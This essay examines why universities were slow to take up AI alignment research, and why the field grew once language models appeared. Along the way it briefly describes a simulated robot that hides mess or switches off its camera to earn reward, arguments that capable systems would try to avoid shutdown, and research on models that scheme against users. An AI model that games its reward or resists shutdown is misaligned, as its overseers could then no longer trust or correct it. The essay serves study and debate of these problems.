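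Conitzer thought that philosophers made slow progress on such questions, and that even they had trouble agreeing on what the words meant. He and a philosopher at Duke had a grant to study how machines could make ethical decisions, such as what a self-driving car should do when someone is likely to get hurt. He thought this was one of the few areas where researchers could make progress immediately. The grant fits Bostrom's prediction that new money would go mostly to questions that established fields could already study.

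### Two ideas from outside

Some people outside universities thought they had already made progress on the harder questions. In 2017 the computer engineer Wei Dai started a conversation about this on Facebook. He asked Yudkowsky what was stopping academics from producing, or even recognising, certain ideas that outsiders had produced. His examples were Bitcoin and two new decision theories.

Many philosophers accept causal decision theory, under which an agent chooses the action that will cause the best results. Under Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and Dai's updateless decision theory, an agent chooses as if its decision also determined what any exact copy or accurate predictor of it would do. Two identical programs following either of these theories would therefore cooperate, even if each could gain by cheating the other.

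Dai was not a neutral judge, since he had also proposed a forerunner of Bitcoin called b-money in 1998. He thought academics had gone so wrong in both areas that outsiders did better to ignore their recent work. He had once tried to build on causal decision theory because he assumed the academic consensus was correct, and had ended up with a theory that was wrong and much more complicated.

The history of Bitcoin only partly supports Dai. Bitcoin is a currency that works without a bank, and its inventor described it in a 2008 paper under the name Satoshi Nakamoto. Dai could think of nothing that Bitcoin used from the hundreds of academic papers on digital money. But in a 2017 article in ACM Queue, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Jeremy Clark traced nearly all of Bitcoin's technical parts to academic papers of the 1980s and 1990s. Its ledger comes from work on proving when someone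 created a document. The puzzles that computers solve to protect the ledger go back to a 1992 proposal to deter junk email by requiring computation for each message. Dai was nearly right about papers on digital money, but wrong if he meant that academics had contributed only the basic tools of cryptography.

Nakamoto's own contribution was to combine the parts. People who solve the puzzles earn new coins, and because the coins get their value from an accurate ledger, these people have a reason to keep it accurate. Academics had most of the parts for years but didn't combine them. Narayanan and Clark write that after Nakamoto did, academics essentially ignored Bitcoin for several years, and that many argued informally that it couldn't work even though it was already working.

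Academics also came closer to the new decision theories than Dai's question suggests. In 1983 Hofstadter argued in *Scientific American* that players who know they all reason identically should cooperate. In 2010 the philosopher Christopher Meacham published a theory that resembles Dai's.

### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky thought the obvious bad incentives were enough to explain what Dai had noticed. He was particularly concerned about AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend. An academic who wanted to do good work on it would have to ignore the rewards for doing other things. She would fall behind in the competition to publish in major journals, and her colleagues would have no reason to read her work. The next generation of academics would then learn from those who had kept competing.

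He also thought Dai had the question backwards. Most institutions in history have never solved a hard intellectual problem, so "success is unusual and calls for explanation, failure doesn't". He compared asking why academics hadn't produced updateless decision theory to asking why a department store hadn't. He thought a few universities in a few countries had once been able to solve hard problems, but times had changed.

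Dai replied that academics had produced complexity theory, zero-knowledge proofs (which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing why) and the standard theories of rational choice. He also cited public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. British intelligence invented it first and kept it secret, but academics reinvented it about four years later with far fewer resources. Dai therefore wanted a theory of why academics could take some steps and not others.

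His examples show that universities can produce new conceptual work, but they date from the 1940s to the 1980s, so they are little evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that things have since got worse. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, describes his own field more recently in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He says that it is full of well-defined problems, and that even a complete outsider can get credit for solving one. But he also asks why his colleagues didn't invent Bitcoin or quantum computing, and whether they overvalue technically impressive mathematics relative to simple but revolutionary insights. Some of them founded a conference to correct this, but it came to look much like the rest of the field.

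If career pressure were the main obstacle, more professors would probably have taken up Good's question once they had tenure. Many academics change topics at that point, but hardly any chose this one. Yudkowsky could answer that by then they had spent years learning to value other work. This answer relies on training and selection as well as rewards, so changing the rewards might take a generation to have much effect.

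Yudkowsky also predicted that paying academics to study alignment won't help while other academics judge the results. He said that funders had already tried this without getting what he considered real work. He complained that Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, had to dumb down a paper on interrupting AI systems to get it published. Yudkowsky predicted a lack of real progress, not a lack of papers, so the large growth of AI safety research in universities since then doesn't by itself refute him. People who disagree with him about what counts as progress will also disagree about whether he was right.

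### Armstrong's answer

Armstrong thought academics were often productive but worked on narrow questions and felt no urgency about anyone else's. He had seen this with his own work on anthropic reasoning, which concerns what people can infer from their own existence as observers. Specialists had long argued about which probabilities were correct in such cases, but Armstrong wanted to drop the probabilities and ask only which decisions were best. He guessed that the specialists found this interesting, but it didn't answer their question. Philosophers who studied how probability relates to decisions might have cared more, but they weren't interested in anthropic reasoning, and Armstrong wasn't willing to translate his ideas into their language.

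Bitcoin fits this explanation well. The people who worked on timestamps, junk email and getting unreliable computers to agree belonged to different research communities, and each community lacked something that another had. Narayanan and Clark report that some researchers still work on the original puzzles without acknowledging that Bitcoin exists. Specialisation also explains Aaronson's other example, quantum computing, better than a general failure of universities does. Much of the early work came from physicists such as Richard Feynman and David Deutsch, who were academics outside computer science.

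If Armstrong is right, academics will take up a question about AI when somebody restates it as a problem in their own field, or when it begins to seem urgent. AI safety research later grew as AI systems became much more capable, which is consistent with this. But those systems also gave researchers something to experiment on, which answered Dietterich's objection, and funding increased. The growth therefore doesn't show how much urgency contributed.

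### Slepnev's answer

Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who had worked on the new decision theories, mostly blamed the outsiders. He found academics pleasant to deal with and thought people like Bostrom weren't excited about updateless decision theory because nobody had explained it well enough. Dai pointed out that many readers of the forum LessWrong had understood an informal version without much trouble. Slepnev replied that Yudkowsky had persuaded those readers in an earlier post to think in terms of decisions, but academics had never accepted that starting point. He expected once they did, they would be uniquely good at developing the idea.

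Dai's first objection was that doctoral students give every field a steady supply of newcomers, yet the missing steps came only from people who stayed out of academia altogether. The second was that Dai could find no academics who had built on the ideas Slepnev and some MIRI researchers had presented at a conference in Cambridge two years earlier.

Still, the outsiders often made little effort to engage with academia. Nakamoto didn't seek peer review or fully connect Bitcoin to the earlier research it resembled. Most discussion of how to make a superintelligent machine safe took place on mailing lists and in conversation. Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute in 2012, admitted that an essay by Yudkowsky on what such a machine should value contained no citations, although philosophers had discussed some of the same questions for centuries. In 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy wrote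 that MIRI often communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways". It believed this had made some AI researchers more dismissive of the problem and others reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI.

If Slepnev is right, academics should respond to the same ideas when someone presents them in a familiar form. Chalmers did this for Good's argument, and the Australian National University lists 427 citations to his article, although his prestige probably helped. The philosopher Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares of MIRI also wrote a paper on a successor to Yudkowsky's decision theory, which the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the discipline's leading journals, published in 2020. Causal decision theory still has far more academic defenders, so a clear explanation seems to have brought the newer theory to academics' attention without persuading many of them.

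### Bensinger's answer

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, doubted that the researchers of the 1940s had been any better at this kind of problem than their successors. Turing and Good knew enough to start thinking seriously about alignment, and some of the scientists at a 1956 workshop on AI believed that human-level machines might not be far off. If earlier scientists had been much better, Bensinger would have expected at least one of them to think about the problem for more than two hours. This may be slightly unfair to Good, who, according to Muehlhauser's history, had seen by 1959 that a superintelligent machine would need human-friendly goals. But neither he nor anyone else developed the point much further at the time.

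Bensinger suggested that people, or at least those using the standard scientific methods of the twentieth century, are bad at conceptual problems. Before about 1880, he thought, scholars were good at exploring strange hypotheses but bad at testing them. For the next hundred years scientists demanded tests and precision, which brought rapid progress wherever tests were possible but made them slow to consider anything that wasn't obviously testable. In quantum mechanics, for example, physicists took about 50 years to go from finding Schrödinger's cat weird to considering that large objects might really be in two states at once.

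This would explain Dai's counterexamples if the earlier conceptual breakthroughs were just the easiest ones. Dai thought this was the best explanation he had seen, and added that mailing lists and blogs had let people reach slightly harder ideas. The explanation is hard to test, because anyone can say after a breakthrough that it must have been easy. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, also objected to treating all disciplines alike. She saw no sign of decline in mathematics and physics and thought the problem was mainly in philosophy.

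If Bensinger is right, outsiders will eventually get stuck too, even though they don't need to publish in journals. MIRI's later history fits this. In 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Yudkowsky's account explains why academics didn't solve the problem, but not why an institute free of academic incentives made so little progress. However, a few people with a small budget may fail at something a whole discipline could do.

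### Were the ideas any good?

All four explanations assume that academics overlooked something valuable, but they may have looked at these ideas, or similar ones, and reasonably decided they weren't worth pursuing. Kosoy thought that updateless decision theory still lacked a solid mathematical foundation, and that the case for its importance to AI alignment was only marginally strong. If she was right, a mathematician could have good reason to ignore the theory, apart from any career incentives.

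In 2016, Open Philanthropy assessed MIRI's research by asking four technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review recent work that MIRI considered among its best. Most of it was about how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check, which Dai considered the next step after updateless decision theory. The reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. However, the reviewer of a paper on programs that reason about programs like themselves thought few computer scientists could have written it.

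This review was the closest the outsiders' ideas came to a fair test, because the reviewers were paying attention and had no journal's reputation to protect. However, Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, and the outside reviewers didn't see the newest result, which MIRI considered more impressive than its older work. MIRI had also predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions. If so, an unfavourable review is weak evidence about the quality of the work, but MIRI could also hardly expect academics to adopt results that outsiders can't appreciate without long private discussions.

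Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, called the reviews a very valuable record of what experts thought. Open Philanthropy was unsure of its verdict and gave MIRI $500,000 despite its reservations. It did so partly because few people were qualified to judge the work, and because the adviser who had thought about such problems the longest was also the most optimistic. It later increased its support to $3.75 million over three years.

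Weak mathematics might explain why academics passed over the new decision theories, but not why they ignored Good's argument, which takes only a few sentences. Chalmers's critics showed that academics could dispute it without any new mathematics. But in 1965, a computer scientist who found it convincing would have had no machine to experiment on and no obvious theorem to prove.

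## What brought AI safety into universities?

By the early 2020s computer scientists had machines to experiment on, and many began to study AI safety, or how to prevent serious harm from AI systems. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, says most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI systems at Harvard, now calls it a "super, super hot topic".

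### From 9 papers to 999

The best figures come from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading conferences in machine learning, where conference papers matter more than journal articles. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that these conferences had accepted since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts, and counted 2,328 as AI safety. The 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS.

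| Conference year | Papers on AI safety | Proportion of everything accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 1 in 300 |
| 2020 | 26 | 1 in 141 |
| 2021 | 31 | 1 in 151 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1 in 104 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1 in 66 |
| 2024 | 370 | 1 in 24 |
| 2025 | 744 | 1 in 16 |
| 2026 | 999 | 1 in 12 |

The growth of the conferences explains little of the rise in safety papers. The conferences accepted 2,701 papers in 2019 and 12,249 in 2025, but if safety had kept its 2023 share, there would have been about 187 safety papers in 2025 instead of 744.

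Some of the growth may be relabelling. After the 2003 controversy over NIH grants, researchers kept words like "gay" out of their summaries, whereas AI researchers now have an incentive to add "safety" to theirs. But student interest has grown too. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, received roughly 20 times as many applications as three years earlier, according to Transformer.

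The number of specialists has grown much more slowly than the number of safety papers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 300 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2022 and 600 in 2025, while the number doing other safety work, such as policy, rose from 100 to 500. Safety papers at the three conferences rose about fifteenfold over the same years, so people who mainly work on something else probably wrote many of them.

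### A sponsor from the wrong speciality

Krueger went into AI because he was worried about it. In 2012 he watched an online course by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, and decided that human-level AI was perhaps a couple of decades away rather than a century. He started a master's degree in Montreal the next year, as he recounts in *Diary of a Doomer*, his account of 12 years arguing about AI risk. He hoped to learn what the experts thought, but most of them hadn't thought about it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after AI overtook people, Krueger said it would probably eat the earth, and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

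Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) got AI researchers talking about safety, mostly by annoying them. The press covered it so widely that they felt they had to defend themselves, and Krueger thinks they wouldn't have engaged with the subject otherwise. One of his supervisors, Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, played down the danger on the radio and sent the interview to the research group's mailing list. Krueger objected, and the discussion ran to 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

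AI researchers could dismiss Bostrom as a philosopher, but Stuart Russell of Berkeley had co-written the main textbook on AI and had been speaking publicly about the risk since a conference panel in 2013. In *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger says this should have been a turning point, but the deep-learning researchers around him wrote Russell off as a representative of "good old fashioned AI", the older methods that theirs were replacing. Chalmers had got philosophers to discuss an intelligence explosion because they respected his work on the mind. Russell had at least as much prestige in AI as a whole as Chalmers had in philosophy, but less among deep-learning researchers, whose work was about to matter most.

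Krueger had some effect on Bengio, who soon went from calling his concern about AI nonsense to saying that a few people should probably think about it. In 2016 Russell founded a research centre at Berkeley, with about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy, which gave students who shared Krueger's concern somewhere to go. Even so, Krueger later told Canada's parliament that human extinction was a taboo topic for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they talked about it. Krueger is an advocate with a low opinion of his opponents' arguments, so his account is better evidence of how colleagues treated him than of why they disagreed.

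### The robot and the vase

Also in 2016, researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which restated some of the old worries in terms of machine learning. Its main example is a cleaning robot. If the robot's reward depends only on how fast it cleans, it may knock over a vase in its way. If it gets a reward whenever it sees no mess, it may cover the mess up or switch off its camera.

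A student can build such a robot in a simulation, change the reward and count the broken vases. This made part of the topic "hard" in Akerlof's sense, because referees could check whether one method broke fewer vases than another. But the example left out what had worried Good. A robot in a simple simulation can't outwit the person who checks its work, so success with vases may be weak evidence about a machine that can.

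Krueger credits the paper, and the first workshop on AI safety at a top machine-learning conference, with giving the problem some legitimacy. Strangers at conferences stopped mocking him when he told them he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone. Instead, they said that was cool and described their own work on computer vision. But in 2019 the three big conferences still accepted only nine safety papers. A sponsor and a set of well-defined problems had made the subject respectable but not popular, although three years may be too short to judge. *The role of academia in AI safety* suggests that the problems still weren't concrete enough, and that this held back some extraordinary researchers who already thought the subject important.

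### Failures that anyone could see

Language models gave researchers real systems that plainly did not do what people wanted. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had learned to predict the next words of a text. It could answer many questions, but it might also respond to a question with a list of similar ones, because such lists are common on the internet. Getting useful answers from it took skill, so companies had a commercial reason to work on alignment. One of the main methods they adopted, training a model on people's judgements of its answers, had come partly from safety researchers.

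Krueger says this technological change brought AI safety into universities after years of argument had failed to. For a while, students at every conference told him they wanted to work on alignment but their professors called it a waste of time. He had heard the same complaint from students in the early days of deep learning. From about 2021, professors who had been in the field longer than he had began asking him what to do about the risk of extinction. In May 2023, Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement, which Krueger had initiated, saying that this risk should be a global priority.

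The number of safety papers nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2024. Most of the 2024 papers would have been written in the year or so after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which fits the idea that better models caused the growth. But the statement came out in the middle of that period, so the dates can't separate the effect of the models from that of famous people saying they were worried. Hinton and Bengio had changed their minds partly because of the models, and they had the standing among deep-learning researchers that Russell lacked.

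### Conversations with 97 researchers

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers one at a time, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Nearly all had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML the year before. Gates put two arguments to them: that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut down.

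Gates contacted 86 of the researchers again five to six months after their interviews, and 82 replied. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) reports that 51 percent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it led them to do something new at work. Oddly, none of that 15 percent had expressed interest in working on alignment during the interview.

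Hardly anything predicted which researchers would report a lasting effect. Those who had found the arguments convincing were no more likely to report one, and neither were those who expected human-level AI soon. The exception was saying during the interview that they had changed their mind about something, which had a correlation of 0.49 with a lasting effect. This is little help in deciding whom to talk to, because it is only known after the conversation.

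Sympathy for the arguments was easier to predict. Researchers who accepted both arguments tended to come from higher-ranked universities (a correlation of 0.37), and those who rejected them had less-cited work on average. This doesn't fit the idea that AI safety appealed mainly to people who couldn't succeed at anything else. Prestigious researchers may feel freer to agree with an odd argument, or they may have seen the best models earlier. However, Gates looked at many pairs of variables without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some of the correlations may be flukes.

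When Gates asked researchers whether they would work on alignment, many wanted to know which problems were close to their own. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested, and almost all of those said they would need to learn more, or need a specific question or some incentive. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also cites Gates's finding that machine-learning researchers prefer technical material by their peers to philosophical material. The biomedical scientists Myers studied were similarly reluctant to move far from their own work.

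Gates had no comparison group of researchers who weren't interviewed, and people may tell a friendly interviewer that the conversation mattered. But the follow-up took place before ChatGPT came out, so excitement about it can't explain the answers.

### What the grants paid for

Philanthropists had been funding academic work on AI safety for years before it became popular. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, gave about $7 million to 37 research teams, most of it from Elon Musk. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, though only some of that went to universities.

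Large government grants came later. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 and announced its first 60 grants in February 2026, when the fund had reached £27 million. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of this, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business also backed the project. Some of the money for independent research on controlling AI therefore comes from companies that build AI.

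UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Divided among all the applicants, £27 million is about £34,000 each, a tiny fraction of what Myers estimated a biomedical scientist would need to change direction. AI researchers may change direction more easily than biologists, but most of the applicants probably weren't planning to change much.

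The winners' projects suggest the same thing. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT study how rules and information affect people's behaviour, and they are applying that theory to AI systems. One of their subjects is "memory design", which uses a developer's ability to make an AI system forget something, an ability employers don't have with staff. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing an AI training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model will result. Armstrong had expected academics to take up a question about AI once somebody restated it as a problem in their own field, and this fund paid academics to restate the questions themselves.

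The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, enough to hire people for a few years but not to build a department. The government had planned to open a second round in the summer of 2026. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely this year, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. The institute had already run a smaller programme on protecting institutions such as hospitals and financial markets from AI risks. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports that 20 projects, chosen from more than 300 applications, won up to £200,000 each.

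These grants came too late to explain the growth in papers up to 2025, and philanthropy doesn't seem to explain most of it either. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the big conferences had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Papers with no such link therefore rose from 4 to 804. The count covers only organisations on a fixed list and misses about a tenth of affiliations, but correcting for that wouldn't change the conclusion. Money may still have had an indirect effect, for example if professors who never applied for a safety grant took up the topic because their best students wanted jobs at AI companies.

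### Was academia there all along?

Academics may have contributed to AI safety long before they used the name. In 2017 the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on AI safety. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argues that this estimate leaves out academics in neighbouring areas, such as those studying why image-recognition systems make mistakes. It argues that their contribution was at least comparable to that of effective altruism, the movement behind much of the early philanthropic funding. The essay expresses high confidence that the contribution was notable but low confidence in its numbers.

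Suppose 10,000 academics work in neighbouring areas and a tenth of their work is relevant to AI safety. If relevant work done with another aim is a fifth as useful as a specialist's, they contribute as much as 200 specialists, twice as many as 80,000 Hours counted; if it is only a fiftieth as useful, they contribute as much as 20. The estimate depends almost entirely on this ratio, which nobody has measured.

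Critics of this way of counting think work with other aims should be discounted steeply, because alignment needs sustained attention and people rarely solve its central problems by accident while working on something else. They also point out that almost any topic looks less neglected if one counts work on related topics. Universities employ many zoologists, but that doesn't show that academics pay enough attention to the suffering of farm animals. If a safe system needs solutions to two parts of a problem, extensive work on one can't make up for a gap in the other.

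The amount of AI safety research found depends heavily on how it is defined. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, from a data project at Georgetown University, finds about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023. The narrower count at the three conferences finds 215 papers from 2019 to 2023. ETO searched a far larger literature, but it also used a much broader definition, meant to include everything close to safety. By that definition, universities had always been heavily involved. In ETO's *AI safety*, only two of the ten institutions that published the most from 2019 to 2024 are companies. Carnegie Mellon University comes first, with 646 articles.

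Even the broad count amounts to only about 2 percent of AI research. It shows that academics were producing useful tools and training people, which helped AI safety grow quickly once its problems resembled theirs. Few of these academics would have said they were working on how to control a machine more capable than its makers, and the count doesn't show that they were.

### Philosophers who say no

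Philosophers could study that question without waiting for better machines. Two volumes of essays on the singularity, published in 2012 and 2017, followed the 26 commentaries on Chalmers. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, hosted a group of philosophers for several months to work on AI risk, and *Philosophical Studies*, a leading journal, prepared a special issue on AI safety.

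One sign that philosophers took the subject seriously is that some of them argued carefully against it. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, says it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, but he still argues against it for 25 pages in *Philosophical Studies*. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to human levels of it. He disputes only the claim that their intelligence would then grow extremely fast for a long time.

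The claim is stronger than it may sound. If intelligence grew by 2 percent a year, it would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Bostrom considers a model in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold just before 18 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad compares this to a well-known forecast from 1960, which extrapolated the growth of the world's population to predict that it would become infinite by 2026.

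His main reason to expect slower growth is that good ideas become harder to find. In the United States, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 new drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, but only because companies put enough extra money and labour into them to offset an eighteenfold fall in research productivity.

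A defender of Good can accept all this and reply that the machines would do the research. Suppose each doubling of their ability takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, but also doubles the amount of research they can do in a year. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If the first took a year, their ability would in theory become infinite after four years. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the last, each one takes 50% longer than the one before, and there is no explosion. The dispute over Good's argument is now about how quickly research gets harder, and economists have data on this from other industries.

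Thorstad had earlier worked at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, which depended heavily on donors who take AI risk seriously, so their money evidently didn't determine his conclusions. Other philosophers worry about money from companies. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* discusses an open letter with over 150 signatories that asks journals to make authors disclose ties to the AI industry. The essay supports disclosure because a philosopher with such ties can write sound arguments and still ignore inconvenient questions. It also suggests that companies may fund research on existential risk because it makes their products look powerful.

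But the essay argues that academic incentives in philosophy are stronger in the other direction. It cites the philosopher Peter Königs, who argues that an article about AI is far more likely to be published if it criticises the technology, and it adds that grants go to people who can find ethical problems. It offers no data on rejected papers, so this is an impression, and AI may deserve the criticism. If the essay is right, philosophers have a professional reason to write about the dangers of AI even if the subject doesn't interest them. Thorstad's paper shows that they can also publish by attacking a famous claim about those dangers.

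### Why so much of the work happens elsewhere

Many people who work full time on AI safety are still at companies and non-profits. One reason is computing power. According to Transformer, training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies also keep their best models closed, and Krueger says many researchers feel they have to join a company to study them, although some employees say they have little more access than academics do. Pay is another reason, since a typical doctoral student in computer science receives about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

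Universities are also slow. The fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, contrasts this with three years in other fields. A six-year tenure clock makes little sense to someone who expects human-level AI within two years. Much of the discussion about AI safety therefore takes place on internet forums, where anyone can respond the same day. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* advised people on these forums to make their best ideas accessible to academics, who mostly read papers.

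Researchers who leave academia still face incentives. From around 2022, as companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind turned their research into products, they tightened control over what staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications. People who expected trouble getting a project cleared wondered why they should put time into it. A former OpenAI researcher also said claims about how good AI would be had to meet a much lower bar than claims about its downsides.

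This is anonymous testimony about one company, and Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembers being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure. A company can also have good reasons to withhold results, for example if they would help someone misuse a model. But the employee describes the same effect that Kempner found among researchers on sexual behaviour, some of whom dropped studies that nobody had forbidden. A count of rejected papers would miss work dropped at this stage.

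Non-profits avoid company review but depend on a small circle of donors, most of them with ties to effective altruism. The largest, Coefficient Giving, is also the main funder of Transformer, which nonetheless criticises the arrangement. Researchers who know what a few donors like may all move towards the same topics. Many beginners have recently taken up mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the individual parts of an AI model compute. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge misguided and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. In 2024, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave a less critical explanation, citing free pizza, students' need for advisers and funders' need for people to fund.

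Funders, employers and researchers in the field also often know each other socially. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. Recruiting acquaintances saves time but makes shared mistakes more likely to survive, as they can in Akerlof and Michaillat's model, where scientists promote people who share their beliefs. Language researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues warned that research on whether AI systems scheme against their users could repeat the errors of the 1970s, when scientists who hoped that apes could learn language read too much into the apes' behaviour. Summerfield's group thought that a tight-knit community of worried researchers might be too quick to see signs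 of rogue behaviour.

### How much was merit?

Good's argument was as interesting in 1965 as it was in 2023, so its intellectual interest can't explain why academics took it up when they did. Krueger says he was always surprised that so few AI researchers were drawn to these questions by curiosity alone. He thinks the field became interested because alignment methods turned out to be useful for language models.

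The topics of the conference papers support him. Nearly three-quarters are about interpretability, training models to behave as intended, making them robust to deliberately misleading inputs, or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). A researcher can do all of these with an existing model and report a score. Only 27 of the 2,328 papers are about agent foundations, the more abstract study of how an ideal agent would reason and decide. Bostrom predicted this would happen when money reached the subject. But the conferences accepted even fewer papers on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to misbehave, though that work is largely experimental. Some kinds of research may be rare at these conferences because they are new or because people publish them elsewhere.

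AI safety deserved more attention once language models existed, because an extra year of work on alignment could achieve more than it could have in 2010. Most of the uptake seems to have come from this change, with Russell and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* making it easier for academics to respond. Fashion probably contributed too. By ETO's broad count, the average safety article has 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general, so academics have had a professional incentive to join the field. Safety may also have grown partly because it concerned language models, which were a rapidly growing area of research. Counting safety papers as a share of papers on language models alone would help test this.

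A decline in demand would be better evidence than the boom of why academics work on AI safety. In late 2025 Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability, which is part of the largest safety topic at the conferences. If other companies do the same and academics continue, some academics presumably find the problem interesting, but others may have spent too many years on it to leave.

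## What would lead academics to take up an AI question on its conceptual merit?

Most academics who work on AI safety took it up once language models gave them something to measure. It is harder to interest them in a question for its conceptual merit, that is, as an intellectual problem apart from fashion, funding or urgency. Good's argument had that merit in 1965, but hardly anyone in a university worked on it. People who have since tried to recruit academics disagree about what was missing. Some think the subject needs better results, some a way to judge them, and others a better translation or just more jobs and money.

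### Theorems first

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy believes that scientists at their best choose problems because they seem interesting, not because of their consequences, and that their other motives are prestige and grants. In 2017 she argued that to attract academics, people working on alignment would therefore have to produce a critical mass of impressive mathematical results that would be interesting whatever their use. In her view, one person or a small group usually makes the conceptual breakthrough by taking a bold risk, and other academics rush in to get the remaining easy results once there is a solid core.

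A doctoral student who reads a paper with five theorems and sees an obvious sixth can prove it without deciding whether the subject matters, but if there are no earlier results to extend, she first has to persuade her supervisor that there is something to study.

According to a participant in the online discussion *Mathematicians are feeling the doom* (2026), MIRI tried something like this from about 2012 to 2014, when it presented alignment as a problem for mathematicians more than for programmers and tried to divide it into pieces that mathematicians would enjoy. Open Philanthropy's reviewers were unimpressed by the results, so MIRI may never have reached Kosoy's critical mass. Another participant thinks many of the problems were either ill-defined or too hard.

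One of the ill-defined problems comes from decision theory. Suppose a program is choosing between A and B, and can prove from its own code that it will choose A. To compare the two, it has to work out what would happen if it chose B. But "this program chooses B" is a false mathematical statement, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a falsehood, including that choosing B would earn a million dollars. The program needs a better way to reason about such statements, but a mathematician can't prove that a proposed way is right until somebody decides what "right" means here.

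That is philosophical work, and it must come before the theorems that would attract academics. In Kosoy's account, it falls to whoever takes the bold risk. She has taken one herself by working outside a university on a mathematical theory of safe AI. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy on the Value of Theoretical Research*, Petillo introduces her approach by contrasting it with the usual debates about whether machines have goals or understanding. Everyone can join those debates, Petillo writes, but disagreements become "a clash of intuitions".

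The latest attempt to meet Kosoy's condition is much larger than MIRI's. *Math for AI safety* (2026) invites mathematicians to work on a set of open problems, and the mathematician Lionel Levine has launched a public collection of many more. While he was writing, AI models generated over 100 pages of problems, which he organised into eight research agendas. It is too early to know whether mathematicians will find them interesting. They also aren't what Kosoy asked for, since they are questions and she thought answers would attract people.

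The mathematician Xiaoyu He agrees that many unsolved problems in AI safety are "substantively mathematical". But *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes He's complaint that mathematicians cope with heavy subjects by turning their attention to "enticing little puzzles". This supports Kosoy's view of what attracts mathematicians. It also means that they will weigh a puzzle about AI safety against every other puzzle, and its importance won't count for much.

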